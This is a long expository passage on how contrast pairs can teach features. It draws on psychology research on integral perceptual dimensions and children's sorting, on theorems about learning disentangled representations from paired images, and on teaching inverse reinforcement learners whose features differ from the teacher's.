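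How well people can separate two features may depend on whether the picture is upright. Amishav and Kimchi varied facial features, such as the eyes and mouth, and the distances between them. In upright faces, variation in either interfered with judgements of the other. In upside-down faces, people could judge the facial features without interference from the distances.

Garner and Felfoldy's sorters knew in advance which dimension mattered, whereas someone learning from a near miss has to find that out. But the sorters could still sort integral chips by brightness, though it took them longer. The psychologist Gregory Lockhead accordingly distinguished how people first perceive something from what they can work out about it with effort. Adults have brightness in their vocabulary, but it isn't what they notice first.

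### What the sorting times measure

The two effects have explanations that don't require people to perceive the dimensions as a whole. In the redundant deck, the two kinds of card differ in both brightness and saturation, so they look less alike than the two kinds in the control deck. That alone could make them easier to tell apart. Lockhead and King (1977), in *Classifying integral stimuli*, found that the similarity of the cards predicted sorting times and redundancy did not. They still concluded that people process such cards holistically, but warned that the usual tests of integrality don't separate it from similarity.

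The filtering deck has a different problem. It contains four kinds of card and the control deck only two, so people might sort it more slowly simply because they have more cards to keep in mind. Burns added a third dimension, which separated this effect from interference between the dimensions. He used colour patches that varied in hue, brightness and saturation, and faces that varied in weight, age and gender. Both sets produced the usual interference, although the gains from redundancy were modest. When he let a second irrelevant dimension vary as well, people often got faster, which none of the existing models could predict.

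Later work supports Garner's original view that irrelevant variation causes the interference. Niv, Moran and Algom ran two experiments to test the competing explanations and found no evidence that the number of cards mattered. In an experiment with tones, Huettel and Lockhead confirmed that a wider range of irrelevant variation slows people more, and showed that the order of the tones matters too. Fitousi (2023), in *Dimensional Interaction is Driven by Feature Integration*, considers the mechanism still poorly understood and attributes the interference to how people combine features from one trial to the next. If he is right, a learner who can study two examples side by side may find their features easier to separate than we would expect from the sorting times.

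### A single difference, whatever the teacher changed

Other evidence for integral dimensions comes from asking people how similar things look. Suppose each step in brightness looks as large as each step in saturation. One pair of colour patches differs by five steps in brightness and none in saturation, and another differs by three steps in brightness and four in saturation.

For separable dimensions, the steps add up, so the first pair would be 5 apart and the second 3 + 4 = 7. For integral dimensions, people's judgements fit the straight-line distance better, which puts both pairs 5 apart, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. According to Burns, Attneave found the additive pattern with parallelograms in 1950, and Torgerson found the straight-line pattern with colour chips in 1958. Hyman and Well later found both patterns in the same group of people.

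So when a teacher changes only brightness, the difference looks no smaller or simpler than when both dimensions change. Roger Shepard noticed that people may call one colour "warmer", "deeper" or "pinker" than another, mentioning a single difference even when the experimenter has changed two dimensions. A learner who counted differences this way would accept a pair as a near miss whether one dimension or both had changed.

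Straight-line distances also stay the same if someone describes colours by two diagonal dimensions, one running from dark and greyish to light and vivid, the other from dark and vivid to light and greyish. Similarity judgements then give no reason to prefer brightness and saturation to the diagonals, much as logic gave no reason to prefer "rainy" to "Minnesotan". Researchers dispute whether perception is this neutral. R. D. Melara and colleagues reported evidence that people favour certain dimensions even within integral sets. Kemler Nelson replied in *Processing Integral Dimensions* (1993) that brightness and saturation are real psychological dimensions, but people only occasionally analyse colours into them.

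A learner who goes by overall similarity can still learn from a contrast pair. Suppose the teacher wants the learner to pick out patches with brightness above 5. The positive example has brightness 7, the negative example has brightness 3, and both have saturation 4. A learner who groups each new patch with the closer example will draw the border at brightness 5 for every saturation, as the teacher intended.

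But the two examples must have exactly the same saturation. If the negative example has a saturation of 6 instead, the border tilts, falling at brightness 3 for patches with saturation 1 and at brightness 7 for patches with saturation 9. The learner would then wrongly reject a patch with saturation 9 and brightness 6. A learner who perceived brightness and saturation separately could at least notice that both had changed.

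### Children who sort by overall similarity

Adults and young children may differ in which dimensions they separate. For *Developmental Trends in Free Classification*, Smith and Kemler (1977) cut irregular four-sided shapes out of paper, in six sizes and six shades from almost white to black. They showed 30 children three shapes at a time and asked which two go together. Ten were in kindergarten, averaging five years and eight months old, and the others were about eight or eleven.

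One such trio might have a small black shape, a small white one and a slightly larger light grey one. The black and white shapes match exactly in size, but the white and grey ones look more alike overall. In the two kinds of trio where the children faced this choice, the kindergarteners chose the exact match in 40% and 34% of their systematic groupings, and the eleven-year-olds in 66% and 68%. The eight-year-olds were about evenly divided.

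The younger children preferred overall similarity even when they took their time. In a second experiment, children had to sort four shapes into two pairs, and the kindergarteners worked slowly and sometimes laboriously. When a child had come up with both groupings, the experimenter asked which was best. In the two main kinds of set, the kindergarteners chose overall similarity 64% and 60% of the time, and the eleven-year-olds 13% and 3%.

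Suppose an adult tries to teach a five-year-old "small" by showing the small black shape and the small white one as positive examples. The adult sees two shapes that share the relevant feature, size, and differ only in colour, which doesn't matter here. But the child may see them as a poor match and think the white shape goes better with the slightly larger grey one.

The children's explanations would not have revealed this. Kindergarteners mostly explained their groupings by size or brightness, as the older children did. Smith and Kemler suggest that they had little choice, because English has no word for getting bigger and brighter at the same time. They suspect that the kindergarteners would sometimes have used such a word if it existed. The children's explanations accurately described their groups, but a teacher who took them as proof of a shared vocabulary could be mistaken.

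Evans and Smith (1988) call the shift from overall similarity to single dimensions pervasive, and cite a series of studies that found it. Kemler Nelson (1982), in *Classification In Young And Retarded-Children*, reports that preschoolers had difficulty learning to use single dimensions, so the shift isn't only a matter of preference, though she also found that these dimensions have some reality for preschoolers.

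The materials make a large difference, though. When Smith and Kemler's trios varied in colour and form and contained only one exact match, even the kindergarteners chose it 96% of the time. Cook and Odom (1992) used objects with distinctive colours, sizes and orientations, and found that five-year-olds, eleven-year-olds and adults all avoided sorting by overall similarity. Smith and Kemler had also used undergraduates' ratings to decide how similar their shapes were, so the choices may have been less evenly balanced for five-year-olds. Their results show that an adult can't assume a child will divide up a particular pair in the adult way, but they don't show that young children perceive everything as a whole.

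### Building a feature through practice

If eleven-year-olds separate dimensions that five-year-olds treat as one, the features people use must be able to change. Schyns and Rodet (1997), in *Categorization creates functional features*, produced such changes in the laboratory. They invented unfamiliar computer-drawn shapes called "Martian cells" and taught people to sort them into categories. People who learned the categories in different orders came to describe identical cells using different features, and saw them differently.

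The order in which people learn categories could affect which parts they see. Imagine a cell with a blob and a spike joined together. Someone who has already learned one category of cells with the blob and another with the spike can see two familiar parts. Someone who meets the joined shape first may take it for a single part. If a teacher then removes the spike, the first person notices that one part is missing, while the second sees a familiar part replaced by an unfamiliar one.

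Goldstone and Steyvers (2001), in *The sensitization and differentiation of dimensions during category learning*, tested whether people can learn to separate integral dimensions. They made artificial dimensions, for which people have no existing words, by blending photographs of faces in different proportions and then mixing the blends.

Jones and Goldstone describe the key experiments in *The Structure of Integral Dimensions*. Sixteen faces, or in another version sixteen colours, form a circle in a two-dimensional space. A line through the centre divides them into two categories, so only one dimension matters, and people learn the categories from feedback on each answer. The experimenters then announce new categories and rotate the line by 45 or 90 degrees.

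People did better after the 90-degree turn than after the 45-degree turn, even though the 45-degree turn leaves twelve of the sixteen items on the same side of the line and the 90-degree turn leaves only eight. The 90-degree turn also makes people use the dimension they had been learning to ignore. Goldstone and Steyvers concluded that the training had taught people to isolate both dimensions, including the irrelevant one. The advantage appeared only with highly integral dimensions, as one would expect if it came from learning to separate them. Soto and Ashby (2015) found that training on categories made the relevant dimension more separable.

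Jones and Goldstone then asked whether people learn the second dimension as the one at right angles to the first or as the one statistically unrelated to it in the examples. These are the same when the examples form a circle, so they stretched the circle into an ellipse, where the two differ. In three experiments, people behaved as if they had learned the dimension at right angles. Perception of integral dimensions therefore has a definite geometry before any training, even though people don't experience the dimensions separately. The learner who put the brightness border in the right place relied on this kind of geometry.

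Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut went further, arguing that learning categories can create features that people could not derive from those they already had. Hummel and Kellman (1998), in *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, examine what this claim could mean. Much depends on what counts as an existing feature, since anything a person learns to see must come from differences that the eye can register. It matters more to a teacher whether the learner uses the feature yet. These experiments show that people can acquire a feature by sorting examples, which qualifies the claim that contrasts cannot supply a missing one. But they did so through a course of training, and a single near miss gives a learner far less to work with.

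### Entangled in perception or entangled in the world

Dimensions that always occur together in objects are evidently not always perceived together. A parallelogram can't have a size without also having a tilt, but people separate those two easily. Garner once proposed that integral dimensions must always occur together, as a colour's hue, brightness and saturation do, but this doesn't distinguish them from size and tilt.

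Features are *entangled* when nobody can change one without changing another, or when a learner can't perceive or encode one independently of another. Brightness and saturation are entangled in perception, but experimenters can change them separately. Garner and Felfoldy easily obtained all four combinations, and the cards in each control deck differed in only one feature.

Whether the mug is on the coaster depends on the positions of both objects, so no scene can change that relation and leave both positions the same. Moving the mug off the coaster also changes the mug's distance from the edge of the table. Someone could slide it parallel to that edge, but its distance from another edge would then change. Pulling the coaster out from under the mug changes the coaster's position instead. A learner that records the relation and both positions therefore can't get a near miss for "on the coaster"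 from any photograph, even though it can perceive all three perfectly well.

More scenes can solve this problem. The teacher shows one pair in which only the mug has moved and another in which only the coaster has moved. In both pairs the mug has come off the coaster, so a learner that looks for a common explanation can disregard the position of each object. But adding scenes can't help with features that stay together throughout the lessons, as "green" and "grue" do.

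Features that are entangled in perception need a different remedy, because the extra scenes may be what the learner finds difficult. The filtering deck, which contained every combination of brightness and saturation, was the one that slowed people down. Putting each dimension in its own chip removed the interference, but a teacher can rarely divide an object that way. Goldstone and Steyvers's participants also saw the two dimensions vary independently, but they learned to separate them after sorting many examples with feedback.

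## Teaching an image model its features with pairs of pictures

Goldstone and Steyvers's participants had looked at faces all their lives before they learned to separate two blended dimensions, whereas an untrained neural network has only pixels. If pairs of pictures can teach it the features people use, then contrasts can create the vocabulary that near-miss teaching seems to need in advance.

Suppose a computer draws pictures of an object in a room. For each picture, it sets the object's shape, colour and size and the camera's angle, then calculates thousands of pixels from these settings. Researchers call the settings *factors of variation*. In *disentangled representation learning*, a network works backwards from the pixels to a short list of numbers, ideally one for each factor. If only the object's colour changes, exactly one number should change, so every near miss in the factors would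 also be a near miss in the network's numbers.

The usual tool is a variational autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder redraws the picture from that list. Training rewards faithful redrawing and pushes the numbers towards a simple distribution in which they are independent of one another. Researchers hoped this pressure would lead the network to learn the factors, which were also independent.

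### Why unlabelled pictures are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that pictures alone cannot justify this hope. For any two or more independent factors z₁, …, z_d with a continuous distribution, there are infinitely many functions f that turn the factors into a new list with the same length and distribution, without losing information. With each of these functions, every new number depends on every original factor (∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j).

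Two factors are enough to see how this works. Let z₁ be an object's horizontal position and z₂ its brightness, each measured from its average, and let both follow the standard bell curve independently. Their joint density is

(1/2π) · e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

This depends only on the distance from the centre, so a plot of many pictures is a round cloud. Now rotate the cloud by an angle θ:

u₁ = z₁ cos θ − z₂ sin θ

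u₂ = z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A decoder that rotates them back before drawing produces the same pictures just as often.

At 45 degrees, a picture with position 1 and brightness 0 gets the code (0.71, 0.71). If someone moves the object to the centre without changing its brightness, the code becomes (0, 0). Both numbers change, so this near miss is ambiguous to the network. Every angle between 0 and 90 degrees mixes position and brightness in the code. No number of unlabelled pictures can favour one angle over another, because every angle predicts the same pictures.

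The same problem arises with clouds of other shapes. If both factors are spread evenly over an interval, the cloud is a square, and rotating it would move the corners. But we can stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate, and then squeeze the results back into the interval. The cloud is square again, but the factors are still mixed.

The theorem leaves open the possibility that real pictures have some structure that a suitable *inductive bias*, a preference the learner has before it sees any data, could exploit. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested six methods on seven data sets, with six settings for the strength of the pressure and 50 random starting points each, for a total of 12,600 networks. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in how well the networks separated the factors. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for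 the rest.

Some networks did well, but nobody could pick them out without knowing the true factors. When the researchers took the settings that had scored best on one data set and used them on another, the resulting network matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 59.3% of the time.

### What pairs rule out

The learner can use a pair of pictures to check its coding. If it knows that only one factor differs between them, it can reject the 45-degree coding, in which two numbers change. Winston's program used its features to find out what had changed, whereas this learner assumes that little has changed and looks for features that make this true.

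With only one kind of pair, the learner can still mix the factors in many ways. Suppose the factors are colour, size and position, and the learner represents each picture with three numbers, A, B and C. It is told that exactly one factor changes in each pair, but not which one.

1. In the first batch of pairs, only position changes. Two of the learner's numbers must stay the same, say A and B, so neither can depend on position. They can still mix colour and size. A might be colour plus size and B colour minus size, and every pair in the batch would fit.
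2. In the second batch, only size changes, and again two numbers must stay the same. They can't be A and B. Both would then depend on colour alone, and C would have to record size and position together, which a single number can't do in a smooth coding. Say they are A and C. A has now stayed the same through changes of position and of size, so it depends only on colour.
3. In the third batch, only colour changes. A has to change, so B and C stay the same. B was already independent of position and is now independent of colour, which leaves size. By the same reasoning, C depends only on position.

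Each batch needs many pairs from across the whole range of pictures, because a sufficiently crooked coding could fit a handful.

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello, Poole and colleagues proved a general version. In each pair, a random set of factors stays fixed and the other k get new values. The learner knows k but not which factors changed. If there are unlimited pairs, the factors are independent and continuous, and the pictures reveal every factor, then any coding that reproduces the pairs must give each factor its own number. The pairs don't determine the order of the numbers or the scale of each. For example, the learner's third number may be size, and it may run from large to small or stretch part of the range.

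The theorem also requires that, for each factor, two kinds of pair occur whose fixed factors have only that one in common. The three batches above meet this condition. With ten factors and one change per pair, no two kinds of pair would meet it, because any two would have eight fixed factors in common. The same reasoning can still isolate a factor, but it takes more batches. For colour, it takes nine kinds of pair, each of which holds colour fixed and changes a different one of the other factors. A number that stays the same in all nine can depend only on colour.

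A teacher who changes more factors at once can use fewer kinds of pair. Five kinds are enough for ten factors, because there are ten ways to choose two kinds out of five, and the teacher can hold each factor fixed in a different two. Any two kinds then have exactly one fixed factor in common, so the theorem applies even though six factors change in every pair.

In practice, networks learned better from small changes. Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 networks on pairs and compared them with 9,000 trained on single pictures. Their own method compares the codes of the two pictures, treats the numbers that differ least as unchanged, and replaces each of those with the average of its two values. The table gives median scores, where 100 means each number carries information about only one factor.

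| Pictures | Best method without pairs | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes (dSprites) | 30.4 | 47.9 |
| Toys (SmallNORB) | 32.7 | 33.8 |
| Cars (Cars3D) | 27.8 | 54.0 |
| Objects in a simple room (Shapes3D) | 70.9 | 94.6 |
| Photographs of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 28.7 | 40.1 |

Training on pairs helped on all five data sets, though barely on the images of toys. Only the results on the images of a simple room came close to what the theorem guarantees. The method worked best when a single factor changed between the two pictures, and its advantage shrank as more factors changed together.

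Some of the networks also received the name of a factor that had changed. This generally helped when only that factor had changed, but did harm when others had too. A teacher who mistakes a pair for a near miss can therefore do worse by naming a change than by saying nothing.

### Pairs that share a known factor

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, studied learners that are told which factors the two pictures share. They distinguished two properties that people tend to confuse. A number is *consistent* with size if the object's size stays the same whenever the number does. It is *restricted* to size if changing the number changes nothing except size.

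Pairs that share only size guarantee the first property but not the second. For example, a decoder might have two dials. The first sets the size. The second sets the hue, but the decoder adds the first dial's reading to it, wrapping around the colour wheel. Fixing the first dial fixes the size, but turning it changes both size and hue. Pairs of equal size can't expose this fault, because their hues vary as randomly as they would with a correct decoder. Miller used the same trick when he kept "hot" and replaced "rainy" with "Minnesotan". Labelling every picture with its exact size wouldn't expose the fault either, but pairs that share hue and differ in size would.

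Shu and colleagues also proved the overlap rule behind the three batches. A learner that is consistent on size and colour together, and on colour and position together, is also consistent on colour alone. They trained 864 networks on the simple-room pictures, and the results largely matched the theory. Five of the six tests of the overlap rule came out as predicted, and the researchers traced the sixth result to one setting of the network.

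Networks trained for only one of the two properties usually acquired both. The theory didn't guarantee this from the pairs, so the other property must have come from the networks' inductive bias. That bias probably also explains some of the success of earlier work with pairs.

Their proof allows factors to be correlated, as long as a chain of possible pairs links all the combinations that occur. If small red, small blue and large blue objects all occur, small red is linked to large blue through small blue, with one factor changing at a time. If only small red and large blue objects occur, there is no such chain, and the pairs can't separate size from colour, just as the emerald lessons couldn't separate green from grue.

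### When one change causes others

In the weather and coaster examples, changing one thing often changed another. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) allows for this by using pictures from before and after an *intervention*, which sets one variable from outside and lets the effects follow. The learner isn't told which variable was set. If someone tips over the first in a row of standing stones, for example, the two pictures may differ in the state of every stone, but all the differences have one cause.

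The learner can recover the variables and the causal links between them if every variable is intervened on, each intervention cuts its variable off from its usual causes, and all background randomness stays the same between the two pictures. The variables' order and scale are again left undetermined. One learner might record which stones are standing, counting from the front, and another which have fallen, counting from the back, but both have the same features for every practical purpose.

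On three simulated data sets, the largest showing a robot arm pressing buttons on connected lights, the method scored 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 out of 1. A comparison model that learned from the same pairs but assumed the factors don't affect one another scored 0.35, 0.82 and 0.34. A wrong assumption about how factors interact can evidently keep a model from learning them well, even when the pairs are perfect.

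The guarantee fails if the intervention on a second variable still lets the first one influence it, because a coding that replaces the second with the sum of both then fits the pairs equally well. The method also worked less well when the lights were simply on or off, and was reliable only up to about ten variables. Brehmer and colleagues call the setting far from practical.

The guarantee doesn't cover "on the coaster." The theorem requires each variable to have some variation that its causes don't determine, but the positions of the mug and the coaster fully determine whether the mug is on the coaster.

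### Whose factors the network learns

These results show that a large and varied collection of contrast pairs can supply a missing feature, although a single pair cannot. The network started without a number for colour and learned one from the pairs. It did need other things in advance: the assumption that few factors change within a pair, enough numbers to represent the factors, a preference for smooth codings, and pictures in which the factor is visible. For example, it could not learn hue from any number of black-and-white photographs.

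The teacher's vocabulary comes in when the pairs are made, because the network learns the features that the person or program making them varies. For the 2020 experiments, Locatello and colleagues had a program draw a list of true factors, change some of the entries, and produce a picture from each version of the list. Suppose the program had instead moved along the diagonals of the round cloud, always changing position and brightness together in a fixed proportion. The diagonals are also independent factors with the right distribution, so a full set of such pairs would lead the network to the 45-degree coding, which would be a success by the theorem's standard.

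A teacher can convey this vocabulary without naming anything. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that, when each intervention targets a single variable, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from their order. A teacher who sorts pairs into piles, one for each kind of change, therefore tells the learner how to divide up the scene.

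Sometimes neighbouring frames of a video can serve as ready-made pairs. In a video of a robot arm, some joints move between one frame and the next while others don't, so a network might learn the joint angles without anyone listing them. This would suit a teacher who thinks in joint angles, but not one who cares whether the arm is blocking a doorway, which depends on several joints at once.

Once the network has the right features, an ordinary near miss becomes useful again. One pair that differs only in colour is enough to connect the network's third number with what the teacher means by colour. The scale is still undetermined, so the pair doesn't show where red ends and orange begins, and the teacher needs further examples near that border.

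### Results from 2025 and 2026

The impossibility theorem and the guarantee for pairs both still stand. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) relies on both to learn about physical systems, using several runs of the same system in place of paired pictures. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) treats it as well known that recovering individual factors without supervision is impossible in general unless the learner has an inductive bias.

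Much of the newer theory is about biases that could replace pairs. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) recovers the factors up to order and scale by assuming "functional orthogonality", a condition on how the factors shape the data. *DSReg* (2026) reviews another approach, which assumes that each factor affects only some parts of what the learner observes. The theorem allows for such assumptions, but they help a teacher only if the teacher's own features satisfy them.

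Other researchers have assumed less about the changes and proved a weaker result. Earlier guarantees for the general case required interventions that each altered exactly one variable, cut it off from its causes, and came in matched pairs with clearly different effects. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) weakens these conditions and supports the theory with experiments on visual data, but it recovers blocks of factors instead of single ones. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) likewise gives a guarantee for groups of dimensions. Factors within a block can still be mixed in any smooth way. A network might separate the mug from the coaster but mix the mug's colour with its position, which would make a near miss in colour ambiguous.

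Correlations between factors seem to lower scores only slightly, at least in simple scenes. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a method for finding factors that can be recombined into valid pictures under mixing rules that the researchers fix in advance. On the simple-room pictures, the method scored 0.837 out of 1 with independent factors, and 0.798, 0.806 and 0.801 when one, two or three pairs of factors were correlated. The drop is small compared with the differences between training runs.

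A more demanding test changes the correlations after training, because a network that has mixed a dog's breed with its usual background can do well as long as the two appear together. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) sets up such tests, with correlations that differ increasingly from those in the training data.

Evidence from realistic pictures is harder to get, because scoring a network requires knowing the true factors. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers have had to choose between realism and precise evaluation. It offers about 200,000 detailed simulated images and 3 million video frames with known factors. For video, audio and other sequences, *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier work had separated only two factors, what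 stays the same and what changes. It provides six data sets with more than two factors.

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tries to avoid simulation by using a physical apparatus whose control inputs serve as the true factors. A network passes if it recovers the settings that the builders decided to control.

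## Learners that lack or rearrange the teacher's features

The image networks built their features from thousands of pairs, but many learners have fixed features before teaching begins. An autonomous car has only the data from its distance sensors and cameras, while the person teaching it may think in terms like "that cyclist is about to turn". In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) worked out how badly such a learner can do even when it copies the teacher perfectly in the features it can perceive.

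Their learner watches demonstrations and tries to infer the goal behind them. A *reward* gives each state of the world a number for how good it is, and a *policy* specifies what to do in each state. The reward is a weighted sum of the teacher's features,

R(s) = w* · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w* lists their weights, scaled so that w* has length 1. The learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s). The matrix A may drop some of the teacher's features or mix several into one.

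The *feature expectations* of a policy π, written μ(π), are the average totals of each feature that the policy collects over time. Each step counts γ times as much as the step before, where γ is a number below 1. Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy earns w* · μ(π) in total. A learner that matched the teacher's feature expectations would therefore earn the same reward, even without knowing the weights, but the learner considered here can match only Aμ(π).

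### Five cells in a row

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The learner starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. The teacher has a feature for each cell, but the learner has only one feature, which indicates whether the learner is in the central cell.

The best policy is to head right and then go back and forth between cells 4 and 5. Its mirror image, which heads left and then goes back and forth between cells 1 and 2, is the worst policy, because the rewards on the left are the negatives of those on the right.

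With γ = 0.9, a learner that follows the best policy from cell 1 reaches the centre in two steps, which counts as 0.81 of a visit. Starting from cell 2 takes one step and counts as 0.9, and starting in the centre counts as 1. From cells 4 and 5 the learner never reaches the centre, so those starts count as 0. The average over the five cells is 2.71 / 5, or about 0.54. The worst policy gives the same five figures in reverse order, so its average is also 0.54. The table also includes a more timid policy, which goes to the centre and then moves between cells 3 and 4.

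| Policy | Ends up moving between | Discounted visits to the centre | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | cells 4 and 5 | 0.54 | 6.2 |
| Timid | cells 3 and 4 | 4.65 | 2.1 |
| Mirror image of timid | cells 2 and 3 | 4.65 | −2.1 |
| Worst | cells 1 and 2 | 0.54 | −6.2 |

If the learner always makes the same move in the same cell, it has eight policies to choose from, because the end cells allow only one move. Of these, only the best and the worst have 0.54 visits to the centre. A learner that has watched the best policy may therefore adopt either one, since both match what it saw in every respect it can perceive.

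A teacher who knows this might prefer to demonstrate the timid policy, even though it is the worse one, because a learner that adopts its mirror image loses 2.1 instead of 6.2. This matters only to a cautious teacher, since a learner that is equally likely to adopt the policy or its mirror image scores zero on average after either demonstration.

### How much of the goal the learner cannot perceive

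Two policies look the same to the learner when A turns the difference between their feature expectations into zero. Haug and colleagues define the *teaching risk* as the largest part of the reward direction that A erases in this way:

ρ(A; w*) = the maximum of w* · v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The teaching risk runs from 0, when A erases nothing that matters to the reward, to 1, when A erases everything that matters. In the grid, scaling the rewards to length 1 gives w* = (−0.63, −0.32, 0, 0.32, 0.63). The learner's matrix A is (0 0 1 0 0), which keeps the third entry and erases the rest. The third entry of w* is zero, so A erases all of w* and the teaching risk is 1.

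Their first theorem says that a learner with a low teaching risk can't go far wrong if it imitates well. Write μ_T and μ_L for the feature expectations of the teacher's policy and the learner's. If ‖A(μ_T − μ_L)‖ < ε, then

|w* · (μ_T − μ_L)| < ε / σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · D.

The left side is the gap in true reward. D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any difference orthogonal to the null space of A.

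The proof splits μ_T − μ_L into a part that A erases and a part at right angles to it. The second part is shorter than ε / σ(A) because the learner has matched it closely. The erased part can be as long as D, but at most a fraction ρ of its length counts towards the reward. In the grid, ρ is 1 even when ε is zero. The theorem then allows the largest gap that any two policies could have, so it guarantees nothing.

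A learner can sometimes detect the mismatch from the teacher's behaviour. The grid's policies range from 0.2 to 4.65 discounted visits to the centre. A learner that can reward or penalise only the central cell would expect the teacher to visit it either as often as possible or as rarely as possible. The best policy, at 0.54, does neither, so no reward the learner can express explains it. Haug and colleagues prove a general version: whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. Their proof assumes a smoothness that a small grid lacks, but the conclusion holds here too. A learner that checks whether any of its possible rewards explains the teacher's behaviour could therefore discover that it is missing something. It could not discover this from the timid policy, which visits the centre as often as possible and so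 fits the theory that the centre is the goal.

### Why more contrasts do not help

The teacher might try a contrast pair instead, with the best policy as the positive example and the worst as the negative one. The learner registers

Aμ(best) − Aμ(worst) = A(μ(best) − μ(worst)) = 0.

This is an invisible contrast, and the teacher can't make up for it with more pairs of the same kind. Many programs that learn rewards from comparisons assume that a person prefers the first of two options with probability e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the options' rewards. If A makes the options identical, then r₁ = r₂ under every reward the learner can consider, and the probability is always 1/2. The answers to a thousand such pairs have probability (1/2)^1000 under every reward, so they don't help the learner choose between rewards. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026)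 similarly show that if a person attends to only some features, two options that agree on those features give the robot no information.

When the teacher's near miss changes one feature by one unit, the learner registers the corresponding column of A. If that column is all zeros, the learner can't see the contrast, and if it has several non-zero entries, the contrast is ambiguous. But even a matrix with no zero columns can leave the learner unable to represent any of the goal. Suppose a robot making coffee registers only the weight of the cup's contents, and its owner wants more coffee and less milk. Adding coffee improves the drink and adding milk makes it worse, but the robot registers both near misses as an increase in weight, so they contradict each other. Here A = (1 1) and w* = (1, −1)/√2, so the teaching risk is again 1. The robot also can't detect when some of the coffee is replaced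 with the same weight of milk.

### Teaching the feature first

Haug and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone can't guarantee good results for such a learner. They also let the teacher add features, each of which becomes a new row in the matrix A. Adding a feature could mean installing another sensor on a car or robot, or telling a human learner that some neglected quantity matters.

In the grid, the most useful cell to teach first is either end. Adding a feature for cell 5 lowers the teaching risk from 1 to 0.77, and then adding one for cell 1 lowers it to 0.45. Features for the remaining two cells lower it to 0.32 and then to 0. But the first new feature is already enough for this lesson. The best policy visits cell 5 repeatedly and the worst never returns there, so a learner that records cell 5 as well as the centre can tell the two policies apart. The theorem's guarantee covers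 the worst case, and a particular lesson may need much less.

Teaching the learner one feature, its distance to the right of the centre (negative on the left), would bring the teaching risk to zero in one step, but this feature is the reward itself. To exclude such shortcuts, Haug and colleagues restrict the teacher to a fixed list of teachable features, such as the available sensors. Their algorithm repeatedly teaches whichever feature lowers the teaching risk most, and the learner imitates the teacher again after each addition.

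In one experiment on a larger, 20-by-20 grid, each two-by-two block had its own feature, 100 in all. Learners with random matrices of 1 to 100 rows imitated a policy that was optimal for a random reward. The lower the teaching risk, the less the learners' performance varied. Many did well even at fairly high risk, especially when the discount factor γ was large, because a learner that discounts the future only slightly can do well by eventually reaching any rewarding place, without knowing which is nearest.

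In a smaller grid with a few valuable blocks and a few harmful ones, the algorithm usually taught the features for those blocks first. On average, over 100 random grids with 70 teachable features each, the algorithm did much better than teaching features at random and slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner's response to every possible feature. But the simulation method was far slower and needed to know how the learner learns.

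The remedy still requires the teacher to know both A and the true reward, and a person teaching a robot would seldom be able to write down the robot's matrix. The remedy also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Haug and colleagues left other kinds of reward to future work.

### A teacher who may examine the learner

*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2018) studies a teacher who has different features from the learner and can't fully observe what the learner has learned, but may ask it questions. The paper assumes that an invertible linear map connects the two sets of features, so that each description in one corresponds to exactly one in the other. This learner has rearranged the teacher's features without losing any, so the teaching risk is zero for every reward.

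The teacher shows the learner items and uses its answers to estimate its current rule. The teacher then chooses the labelled example that should bring the rule closest to the target, and examines the learner again later. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, this learner approaches the target faster than one that receives its examples passively. They also give bounds on how many lessons and exam questions this takes.

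Take the two moving objects again, where the teacher describes a scene by their two velocities and the learner by the average velocity and the gap. The teacher wants the learner to score scenes by the first object's velocity, but the learner currently scores them by the average. When the teacher asks about a scene where only the first object moves, at speed 1, the learner answers 0.5. It also answers 0.5 when only the second object moves at that speed. Because the learner's score is a weighted sum of the two velocities, the teacher can use these two answers to predict its score for any scene, without knowing that the learner uses the average. In general, if a learner gives numerical scores, the teacher needs to ask only as many questions as there are features.

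Lessons can have side effects, however. Suppose the teacher corrects the learner on the scene where only the first object moves. That scene has an average of 0.5 and a gap of 1, and a typical learner adjusts its two weights in that proportion. In the teacher's terms, this adds 1.25 to the weight of the first velocity for every 0.75 it subtracts from the weight of the second, which did not appear in the lesson. Here the side effect happens to help, since the second object shouldn't count. If the second weight had already been right, the lesson would have made it wrong. The teacher would see this on the next exam. There would be no side effects if the map preserved lengths and angles.

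Liu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and handwritten digits, and acknowledge that their conditions on the map are too strong. For other learners whose workings are hidden, *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) proves that a teacher can efficiently find a nearly optimal set of examples by interacting with the learner.

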